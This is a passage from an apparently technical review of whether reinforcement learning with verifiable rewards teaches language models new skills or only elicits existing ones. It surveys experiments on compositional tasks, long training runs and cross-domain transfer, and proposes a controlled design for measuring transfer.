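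The untrained models failed some test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was 60%. The team also gave the models each step of a problem separately and multiplied the success rates. Across problems, the correlation between this product and the success rate on the whole problem ranged from 0.69 to 0.96.

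If the steps in a solution are independent, their success rates multiply, so the same improvement on each step raises the success rate of the whole solution by a larger factor when the solution is longer. The table is calculated for training that raises the success rate on each step from 80% to 95%.

| Steps in the solution | 80% per step | 95% per step | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 1.2 times |
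| 10 | 11% | 60% | 5.6 times |
| 20 | 1.2% | 36% | 31 times |
| 50 | 0.0014% | 7.7% | about 5,400 times |

The ten-step gain is hard to call a new skill, since the untrained model already solves the problem about once in nine attempts. On the 50-step problem, it would need almost 50,000 attempts for an even chance of one success, so in practice nobody would see it succeed. The ten-step gain therefore counts as elicitation and the 50-step gain as learning, although the training did the same thing in both cases. By Zhilin Wang and colleagues' thresholds, this improvement would turn an unsolvable problem into a solvable one if the solution had between 17 and 40 steps.

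The multiplication argument explains how training can make long solutions reliable, but I put more weight on its failure to explain how a model could learn a step it does not know. If the model never gets one of the ten steps right, the product of their success rates is zero, however good the other nine become.

Part of the gain in this experiment may also come from the models learning to write the invented notation correctly. Their average reward on one-step problems started near zero and rose sharply, which could happen for this reason because the marking program accepted only an exact match in a boxed answer. A more lenient marking scheme, like the one Du and colleagues used, would have separated gains in notation from gains in skill. The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single steps they had mastered, while the Qwen models mostly did not get worse.

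The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether practice on single steps is enough, perhaps because their tasks differ. A chain such as a ⊕ b ⊕ c looks like ordinary arithmetic, which models have learned to work through from left to right. Yuan and colleagues' model evidently did not treat nested functions with opaque names the same way, so it had to learn to combine them.

### What the model needs to start with

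Other studies mostly agree with Yuan and colleagues that practicing separate skills is not enough to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on pairs of separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on individual skills may not prepare a model for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

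There is less agreement on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if it has seen no earlier examples of combining them. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts improved the model substantially if its earlier supervised fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. If the fine-tuning had included none, the model did not improve at all, although it could solve the parts separately. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

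In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, an ICML workshop paper, Ma and Anand (2026) had models write short programs that turn one grid of numbers into another, using a set of 119 basic operations. Before fine-tuning, the models solved none of the problems within 64 attempts. Ma and Anand found that the examples used in supervised fine-tuning mattered most, and that these had to be problems no single operation could solve. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally doesn't qualify, because it is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which is one operation in the set. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on examples with no such shortcut solved 18.3% of two-operation problems within 64 attempts, compared with 0.6% when trained on examples with a shortcut.

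GRPO added little beyond what fine-tuning had achieved. When the model had been fine-tuned only on single operations, GRPO produced no two-operation solutions. When it had been fine-tuned on good examples, GRPO added 2.1 points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more, and scores on problems with three or four operations stayed flat. This is the pattern Yue and colleagues described, here on a task the base model could not do at all.

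Yuan and colleagues' prompts name the functions and the order in which to apply them, so the model only has to carry out the plan. Ma and Anand's model has to find the plan from inputs and outputs, which gives it many more ways to fail before any attempt earns a reward. Their result limits how far Yuan and colleagues' finding extends but doesn't contradict it.

### Watching a shortcut develop

All of these experiments started from models whose pretraining the researchers did not control. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained their own small model, using only a made-up system for rewriting strings of letters. Each letter can expand into certain strings, and each of those strings can contract back into its letter. If ae contracts to c, and bc contracts to a, then bae contracts first to bc and then to a. The pretraining text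 contained long sequences of these expansions and contractions, always applying one rule at a time.

In the GRPO stage the model had to reduce a long string to a single target letter, writing out each move. It earned a reward if the moves followed on from one another and the last letter was right. The reward program did not check whether each move obeyed the rules.

Abdulsalam and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens and set the difficulty by how far the ordinary solution exceeds that limit. It fits at difficulty 1, is one move too long at difficulty 2, two moves too long at difficulty 3, and so on. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 3 of 16 problems at difficulty 2, 1 of 16 at difficulty 3, and none at difficulties 4 and 5. After training with GRPO, the model solved problems at difficulties 4 and 5 within 16 attempts.

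The model merged moves, for example by contracting bae to a directly. Because the team knew every rule, they could check each move the model wrote. Merged moves began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule moves by about iteration 12,500. By the end, most merged moves were ones the model had found earlier, so it was reusing shortcuts it had learned rather than finding a new one each time by luck.

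Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off. It also produced many more merged moves that broke the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain this with the GRPO formula. Take any pattern that can occur in a solution, and a group of G rollouts of which n succeed. Let k⁺ be the number of successes that contain the pattern and k⁻ the number of failures that do. Ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO makes the pattern more common if

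k⁺ ÷ n > k⁻ ÷ (G − n)

Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed, and an illegal shortcut appears in one of the two successes and five of the six failures. GRPO discourages the shortcut because it appears in a smaller share of the successes (0.50) than of the failures (0.83). Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model on the successes, including the one that uses the shortcut.

The model also needed to see long runs of consecutive contractions in pretraining before GRPO could teach it to compress them. When the pretraining text contained few such runs, the model rarely developed merged moves, and raising the total number of contractions without lengthening the runs did not help.

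This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce something the base model practically never does, since nobody can claim that a merged move was already in the pretraining text. But the problems were difficult because of the length limit. With more room, the pretrained model might have solved some of the harder ones with ordinary moves, so the new skill is doing in one move what the model could already do in several.

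To test the result in a real language model, the team trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. They replaced the gate names with opaque tokens and used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to remove one gate at a time. The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solution fitted the limit, but rarely solved circuits with longer step-by-step solutions, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at the four harder levels within 16 attempts, and all of these solutions used a valid merged step.

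| Merged step | Needed during training? | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | no | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | no | 0 of 11 |

Qwen3-4B's pretraining data certainly covered Boolean algebra, so the model may have already learned these identities and only needed to learn which token meant which gate. The last row is evidence against that explanation, because the identity there is just as standard and the model never used it. The model used only the shortcuts it had practised and one closely related to them.

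### When no attempt earns a reward

In GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem when every rollout fails, so problems it rarely solves seldom contribute to training. With groups of 16 rollouts, a problem the model solves 1% of the time produces at least one success in 15% of groups, compared with 1.6% of groups at a 0.1% success rate and 0.16% at 0.01%. Language models give every text some probability, so the success rate is never zero unless the sampling method excludes unlikely tokens. In practice, though, a training run ends long before such rare successes have a noticeable effect.

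In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied this limit with puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old browser game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, each of which asks for a program that accepts only tapes containing a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, which puts its average success rate below about 0.02%. Each training step used 768 rollouts, so at that rate GRPO would see a success at most once every five or six steps. The model made no progress when it was rewarded only for fully correct programs.

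They got round this by first giving partial credit, rewarding the model for the share of test cases each program passed. This helped at first but soon stopped helping, and the share of fully correct programs stayed below 0.01%. They then took the model from an early point in this training and switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs were fully correct. Then the rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%, a jump that researchers call grokking.

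A team that had stopped after 300 steps would have concluded that the training had failed. The experiment is better evidence of learning than most, because the language was new and the starting model had no measurable success. The evidence is narrow, though, because the test puzzles came from the same family as the 742 training puzzles. One general method for finding a sequence would solve nearly all of them, so the model may have needed to discover only that method. Sun and colleagues say that on easier problems, or with weaker training set-ups, reinforcement learning mainly sharpens existing skills.

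Partial credit is easy to give in programming, where the tests already exist. In mathematics, someone has to judge the intermediate steps, which takes a lot of work. Pan and colleagues describe models trained to score each step of a solution. These provide more frequent feedback than a reward for the final answer, but training with them reintroduces a learned scoring model, which RLVR was meant to avoid.

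The other way to get around the limit is to include easier training problems, which requires no change to the reward. Abdulsalam and colleagues made 60% of their training problems short enough for the ordinary solution, so the model always had some successes to learn from. Yuan and colleagues trained on problems involving two functions and saw gains on problems involving five. The limit therefore applies to each problem separately, and practice on related problems can make a hard one solvable.

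### Runs of thousands of steps

Most academic RLVR runs last a few hundred steps. The best-known argument for longer runs comes from ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which NVIDIA researchers published in 2025. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, the researchers claim that long training can make a model solve problems that its base model fails even with extensive sampling. Sun and colleagues trace the evidence to tasks on which the base model did poorly, particularly puzzles that arrange letters in a two-dimensional grid.

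NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 3,000 steps on five kinds of task. ProRL v2 keeps the KL penalty, which limits drift from a reference copy of the model, but periodically replaces that copy with a newer one so the model can move further from its starting point. It also filters the problems during training and penalises overlong answers. NVIDIA reports continued gains whether the model gets one attempt at a problem or many, and less word-for-word overlap between its output and the pretraining data.

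These are a developer's claims about its own method, and several things changed at once. Measuring how much the longer training contributed would require a short run on the same five kinds of task, or a long run on mathematics alone. A gain in pass@k on a task the base model rarely solves is still stronger evidence of a new skill than a gain in pass@1 on MATH-500.

Training for more steps also stops helping at some point. *BroRL* (2025) starts from a ProRL v2 model after 3,000 steps and compares two ways of continuing, one of which adds more steps with the same 16 rollouts per problem.

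| Further ProRL training | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Logic and puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 225 steps | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 535 steps | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |

The paper calls this stagnation and decline, but the differences are so small that "no change" is the safer description. The other approach sampled many more rollouts per problem and took fewer steps. After 98 hours, that model was ahead on all three measures. One plausible reason is the zero-success limit. A problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts yields at least one success in 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts, but in 40% of groups of 512.

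*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, distinguishes two reasons a run may stop improving. In a collapse, the rollouts for each problem become all correct or all incorrect early on, and the training signal disappears. In saturation, the rollouts still differ, but the model already solves about as many problems as it can. The guide advises against pushing a saturated run further, and says that at the scale of its runs reinforcement learning "mostly sharpens ability the model already has".

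Longer training seems to help when it includes problems slightly too hard for the model. The late jumps in the rewriting system and the Manufactoria puzzles both came on such problems. When the model can already solve most of the problems, extra steps add little. The 2,000-step extension by Du and colleagues falls in between, with a modest gain on ordinary mathematics.

### From small models to frontier systems

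Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Ma and Anand replicated their finding about training examples on a 32-billion-parameter model, but even that is probably small compared with the models that leading developers sell. Those developers rarely publish the checkpoints that outsiders would need for a comparison.

There are reasons to expect reinforcement learning to teach more at larger scale. A larger model knows more of the component steps and has seen more examples of combining them, which Abdulsalam and colleagues and *Select and Improve* found necessary. A developer with a large budget can sample more rollouts, and so find rarer successes, and can supply problems at every level of difficulty. If each step becomes slightly more reliable, the improvements multiply across steps, so the gains are largest on the long tasks that these systems are meant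 to do.

It is also reasonable to doubt that these results extend to commercial training runs. The synthetic tasks have clean steps, exact answers and rules that fit in a few lines, and Yuan and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. A proof or a large program has no fixed list of steps, and it is often unclear which step went wrong. A stronger base model may also already solve most of the problems that a developer can check automatically, leaving reinforcement learning less to add. The small studies show that RLVR can build some skills under favourable conditions, but they give little evidence of how often those conditions hold in a commercial training run.

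A system that solves an open problem in mathematics can't have recalled a published solution, because there wasn't one, although it may have used published partial results or a method from a neighbouring field. This rules out the simplest form of contamination, but it doesn't show which stage of training supplied the skill, since the system had been through pretraining, mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning before it attempted the problem.

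A developer could test whether reinforcement learning added a skill by giving the same problem to the model from before that training, with the same tools and number of attempts. Both would need many attempts. If the finished system succeeds once in 100 attempts and the earlier model fails all 100, the earlier model's true success rate could still be as high as 3%, so the comparison would not even show that the earlier model was worse.

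## Whether gains carry over to other subjects

Programs can check answers in mathematics, programming and puzzles, but not in most of what people ask language models to do. Developers therefore hope for transfer, where rewards in one subject also improve a model in others. If a model scores higher in subject B after training on subject A, that is evidence that the training raised the score. A claim of transfer also needs evidence that the model learned something from A that applies to B.

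A model that learned a method from logic puzzles might use it to solve more mathematics problems. In Knights and Knaves, a puzzle common in this research, each character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver works out who is which from their statements. The usual method is to suppose that one character is a knight, follow the consequences, and drop the supposition if they lead to a contradiction. Solvers also use this method in competition mathematics.

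The other explanation is that the model could already do the mathematics, and almost any training would have brought it out. A few hundred steps on puzzles might teach it to write longer answers or to end them in the expected format. Its mathematics score would then rise even if it had learned no reasoning from the puzzles. The science gains that Wang and colleagues saw after training on one mathematics problem are consistent with both explanations. Mao and colleagues got gains even from prompts of random tokens, as long as a mathematics instruction came with them.

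### Gains where the model is already strong

Wu, Wang and colleagues (*Mirage or Method?*, 2025) tested whether random rewards and training on a single problem work outside the usual combination of Qwen models and mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for 300 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using a clipping band from 0.8 to 1.28.

They trained on DeepScaleR for the mathematics tests and on the easy part of SynLogic, a collection of 35 types of generated puzzles, for the logic tests. They then tested on other SynLogic puzzles, on BBH (a set of multi-step reasoning tasks) and its harder successor, and on KOR-Bench, where each question comes with its own rules so that stored knowledge helps little.

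They explain this by model-task alignment, meaning how well a model's existing abilities fit a task, which they measure by pass@k before training. Qwen was strong in mathematics and Llama was weak. Both were strong in KOR-Bench's Operation category, which defines new arithmetic symbols, and its Counterfactual category, which sets questions in an invented world, but weak on the other logic tasks.

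Operation and Counterfactual are useful tests because neither model is likely to have seen their questions. KOR-Bench came out in October 2024, after both models, and neither model could exactly complete any question when shown half of it. The table gives scores in per cent. "One problem" means training on the single problem selected by Wang and colleagues' variance ranking.

| Model and test | Alignment | Before | True rewards | Random rewards | One problem |
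|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | strong | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen, Operation | strong | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 69.2 |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | strong | 17.2 | 79.6 | 30.8 | 38.4 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | weak | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen, BBH | weak | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen, KOR-Bench Logic | weak | 8.0 | 46.4 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | weak | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 30.3 |
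| Llama, Operation | strong | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Llama, Counterfactual | strong | 86.4 | 88.8 | 87.2 | 88.8 |
| Llama, SynLogic | weak | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

True rewards raised every score in the table. Random rewards helped Qwen in all three of its strong cases, but where a model was weak, they mostly had no effect or did harm. The exception was Qwen's 8.7-point gain on SynLogic with random rewards, which wrong-answer and format rewards did not reproduce. Training on a single problem followed the same pattern. With its own majority vote as the answer key, Qwen scored 69.4% on MATH-500, nearly as high as with true rewards, but only 2.8% on SynLogic.

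Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen on either only its correct rollouts or only its incorrect ones. On MATH-500, it scored about the same both ways, 70.3% with correct rollouts and 68.7% with incorrect ones. On SynLogic, it reached 24.8% with correct rollouts but only 1.5% with incorrect ones. The model could improve with either kind of rollout where it was already strong, but it needed correct ones where it was weak.

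They conclude that contamination does not explain why random rewards work, since both models improved on Operation. Code reasoning does not explain Llama's gain either, because Llama wrote no code on Operation before or after this training. But this is weak evidence about MATH-500, where Qwen may have drawn on both skill and memory of the problems.

The evidence for alignment is weaker than the pattern suggests. Wu and colleagues give no pass@k threshold separating strong from weak. Qwen's one-attempt score was higher on BBH than on MATH-500, yet they rated it weak on BBH, and its score there fell 12.5 points with random rewards. Llama started so high on Counterfactual that no reward could have added much. Its 8.8-point gain on Operation is about 22 of 250 questions, or roughly two standard errors. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-7B gained 16.7 points on MATH-500 in Wu and colleagues' experiments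 but nothing in those of Shao and colleagues. The two teams used different clipping and different algorithms, and *Checking the Checkers* calls the question open partly because studies differ in this way.

One of the one-problem results is hard to accept as it stands. The selected logic puzzle involves restoring missing digits in a calculation, and Qwen never solved it during training. Every rollout earned 0, so the reward had nothing to reinforce, and Wu and colleagues report that the model's entropy and answer length hardly changed. Yet its score on Operation was 42 points higher afterwards, which they do not explain. The most likely cause is a difference in how they measured the scores before and after training, which could also account for the smaller gain of 26.4 points from random rewards.

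Wu and colleagues then trained the model on a single example of each of two easier puzzles, one about sorting words and one about matching brackets. The model soon solved each training example and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on other types of SynLogic puzzle.

### From puzzles to competition mathematics

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) make the best-known claim of transfer from puzzles. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M for 3,600 steps on fewer than 5,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles with three to seven characters. The reward combined a format score of +1 or −1 with an answer score from −2 to +2. Average accuracy on the puzzles rose from 19% to 89%, and accuracy on eight-character puzzles, which were not in the training set, rose from 1% to 67%.

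They then tested the model on mathematics contests and reported relative improvements of 125% on the AIME and 38% on the AMC. For example, going from 8 to 18 right answers on the 120 AIME problems from 2021 to 2024 would be a relative gain of 125% and an absolute gain of about eight percentage points.

Xie and colleagues believe that the model learned general ways of reasoning. Its answers grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000, and words such as "verify" became more common. Longer, more careful answers could well help in mathematics. But the Qwen models' earlier training already included reasoning of this kind, so a control is needed to show that the model learned it from the puzzles. Xie and colleagues could have run a partial control by training with only the format part of their reward, which would have measured how much of the gain depended on rewarding correct answers.

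The contests are described as completely unseen, but this is true only of the puzzle training, since Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the endings of a third of the AMC problems in the test that gave it only part of each problem.

*LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) provides better evidence of transfer, because the areas of mathematics that improved depended on the puzzle used in training. Puzzles that replace digits with letters helped mainly with algebra and number theory, while grid-shading puzzles helped with geometry and topology. Better answer formatting would not obviously favour one branch of mathematics. Training on all the games together raised mathematics scores by 8.22% on average. Scores rose most on moderately hard problems, and stayed flat or fell slightly on the easiest and hardest ones. Better formatting might produce this second pattern, since the model already solves moderately hard problems some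 of the time.

### The same gain from different subjects

If a skill from subject A caused the gain in B, training on an unrelated subject should help B less. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) provide a way to check this in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, where they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on one subject at a time and tested it on several. "Zebra" is a set of logic-grid puzzles, and HumanEval is a programming test.

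| Training on the base model | MATH-500 (%) | Zebra (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4 | 0.3 | 70.1 |
| Mathematics (DeepScaleR) | 76.0 | 21.5 | 82.0 |
| Countdown arithmetic game | 67.2 | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| Programming | 50.8 | 31.2 | 80.5 |
| Knights and Knaves | 68.4 | 30.7 | 60.4 |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 69.0 | 34.6 | 74.4 |
| None, instruction-tuned version | 69.0 | 31.5 | 82.9 |

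Li and colleagues conclude that mathematics and puzzles support each other. The Zebra scores most likely have a simpler explanation, which is that the base model could not at first give its answer in a usable form and any of the five training sets taught it to. Every kind of training raised the score from almost zero to between 21% and 35%, and training on programming raised it slightly more than training on Knights and Knaves. The instruction-tuned version scored 31.5% without any of this training.

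The 12-point gain on MATH-500 from Knights and Knaves is harder to dismiss, because training on programming lowered that score. But Li and colleagues found that programming had made the model's answers so rigid in format that the marking program often could not extract them. The gap between the puzzle-trained and programming-trained models is therefore also partly a difference in format. The AIME 2024 results are no clearer, because Li and colleagues report two scores for the puzzle-trained model under the same template, 20.0% and 10.0%, and the untrained model scored 10.0%.

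The choice of template can matter more than the training. After training on Knights and Knaves, the instruction-tuned model scored 73.2% on MATH-500 with the template used in training and 3.2% with none. Li and colleagues compare templates only for trained models, so it is unclear how high the untrained one could have scored with its best template. Their untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.4%, while the one in Wu and colleagues' experiments scored 40.8% before training and almost exactly 56.4% after training with random rewards.

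In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller comparison on Qwen3-4B. They trained a separate copy of the model for each of four subjects, using 5,000 problems per subject, and tested each copy on all four. The table gives the gains in percentage points. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Trained on | MATH-500 | GPQA | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
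| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Scores on MATH-500 hardly depended on the training subject. Training on Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles, helped almost as much as training on mathematics, but training on mathematics added little on Knights and Knaves. A reasoning skill common to both subjects should carry over in both directions, at least to some extent. Yang and colleagues suggest that pretraining had included a lot of mathematics, which training on any subject could activate, and much less about logic puzzles. This explanation fits the view that reinforcement learning brings out what pretraining already taught, although the team describes its results as transfer.

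The rise in GPQA scores overstates what the model learned about science. If the questions had the usual four choices, guessing would score 25%. The untrained model scored between 8% and 11%, so it must have been losing marks for unfinished or unreadable answers. After training on mathematics it scored 19.6%, which is still below guessing.

The subject a model is trained on does seem to affect transfer in some settings. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) measured transfer among six subjects and found that it varied sharply with the training subject. Training on the subject where a model was improving fastest often did not help the other subjects most. If that pattern holds when compared with controls trained with random rewards, it would be evidence against the view that almost any training is enough.

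*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, first by imitation and then by reinforcement, and tested it on four standard mathematics benchmarks. Unlike the other studies, it compared the effects of the two stages. Averaged over four training seeds, the gains on those benchmarks came with the reinforcement stage, so training on worked examples was not enough to produce them. The comparison does not show whether the rewards had to be correct.

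The next table sets out the controls for the three claims with the fullest results, and for Wu and colleagues.

| Study | Random or format-only rewards | More than one model family | Unseen test in the other subject | Tuned prompt for the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | no | no, only Qwen2.5 | no | no |
| Li and colleagues | no, a format reward only on top of the answer reward | no, only Qwen2.5 | not in mathematics | no |
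| Yang and colleagues | no | no, only Qwen3-4B | generated puzzles, but not MATH-500 or GPQA | no |
| Wu and colleagues | both | yes, Qwen and Llama | yes, KOR-Bench | no |

Wu and colleagues ran the best-controlled test of transfer, though they did not set out to study it. Their logic models, trained on SynLogic, improved on KOR-Bench and BBH. Qwen's score on KOR-Bench's Logic category rose 38.4 points with true rewards and fell 1.2 with random rewards, so the gain depended on correct rewards. It is less clear how far the skill transfers. SynLogic and BBH both include word-sorting and bracket-matching puzzles, so some of the tests closely resembled the training problems.

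### Subtracting the random-reward gain

The gain from training with true rewards minus the gain from training with random rewards is a simple estimate of how much of the gain depends on the rewards being correct. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B both ways, and its MATH-500 score rose 29.1 points with true rewards and 21.4 points with random ones. The difference is 7.7 points, or 38 to 39 of the 500 problems, so on this estimate about a quarter of the gain depended on correct rewards. The same method can be used to measure transfer by training on subject A with each kind of reward and testing both models on subject B.

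The 7.7-point difference is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of the 500 test questions, since its standard error is below three points. But its size depends on when training stops. Halfway through the same runs, the difference was 13.2 points, because random rewards work more slowly.

Separate runs can also differ widely. Mao and colleagues trained one OLMo 2 checkpoint 16 times on the same stored answers, with different random rewards each time. Its score started at 13.5% and rose 4.5 points on average, but about 4.2 of those points came from a single run that ended at 80.0%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B seems steadier, since Shao and colleagues saw its gain again with other seeds, but establishing a reliable difference between rewards takes several runs with each kind. Measurements of the starting model also vary. Yang and colleagues scored Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 at the first step of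 four runs and got between 36.4% and 41.8%.

A leaked test probably makes the difference between true and random rewards too small. Suppose random rewards lead the model to recall the answer to a problem, and true rewards teach it to solve that problem. Both models get it right, so the problem adds nothing to the difference, although only one model learned to solve it. In Wu and colleagues' results for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was 13.5 points on MATH-500 and 32.4 on SynLogic. The SynLogic puzzles were also much harder for the model at the start, so the leak may not be the only reason the two differences diverge.

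Gains from better habits and new skill can also overlap, even on an unseen test. Suppose that on a test of 100 problems, better habits alone would let a model solve 21 more and new skill alone would let it solve 25 more, with 17 problems in both groups. A model with both would solve 21 + 25 − 17 = 29 more. Subtracting the 21 leaves 8, although the new skill would add 25 by itself. The subtraction measures what correct rewards add once the habits have changed.

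Using random rewards as the baseline can also overstate the gain from true rewards, because random rewards can damage a model. On BBH, Qwen gained 17.5 points from true rewards and lost 12.5 from random ones, so 12.5 points of the 30-point difference are harm from random training. Comparing each run with the untrained model as well would show when this happens.

### A design that could separate transfer from elicitation

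A test of whether gains carry over to a second subject would start by measuring how well the model does in that subject before reinforcement learning. The experimenter would tune its prompt on problems kept out of the test, accept correct answers in any format, and treat the trained models the same way. Sampling the original model many times on each problem would also show how many it could already solve.

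The problems in B should be newer than the model or freshly generated, and about as hard as the ones the claim is about.

The experimenter would then train on A with true rewards and, in separate runs, with random ones. Assigning the random rewards by coin flip would change how many rollouts are rewarded, and so the size of the updates. Shuffling the true rewards among the rollouts for each problem would avoid this. If three of eight rollouts were right, three chosen at random would be rewarded. Another run that rewarded only the answer's format would show how much of the gain comes from learning to answer in the required form.

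Random rewards can't show whether the content of A matters, since true rewards in any subject might encourage longer and more careful answers. Testing this requires a third subject, C, that shares no plausible skill with B. If true rewards in C help B as much as true rewards in A, the model has learned something general or has only improved its habits, and the content of A doesn't explain the gain. Training on B itself would show how much room there was to improve.

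Suppose the average scores in B came out like this:

| Condition | Score in B (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained, default prompt | 40 |
| Untrained, tuned prompt | 52 |
| Random rewards on A | 58 |
| True rewards on C | 60 |
| True rewards on A | 70 |

Of the 30-point gain on B between the top and bottom rows, 12 points come from the prompt, 6 from training of any kind and 2 from correct rewards in an unrelated subject. The other 10 come from what the model learned from A in particular. That figure is as rough as any other difference between runs, but it is the part of the gain to explain as transfer. A study with only the top and bottom rows would report all 30 points as transfer from A.

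The evidence would be stronger still if the experimenter predicted which problems in B the model should improve on. If Knights and Knaves teaches a model to work through cases, the gain should be largest on mathematics problems that need this method. *LogicPuzzleRL* found a pattern like this, but a control would have to show that random rewards do not produce it too.

All of this takes more computing power than many academic teams have. Four kinds of training run (true rewards on A, random rewards on A, format-only rewards on A, and true rewards on C), with five seeds each on two model families, make 40 runs. Shao and colleagues' experiments took about a day per run on eight GPUs, and at that pace the 40 runs would occupy an eight-GPU machine for 40 days. Yang and colleagues, who compared four subjects, say they used a single model because their computing resources were limited.
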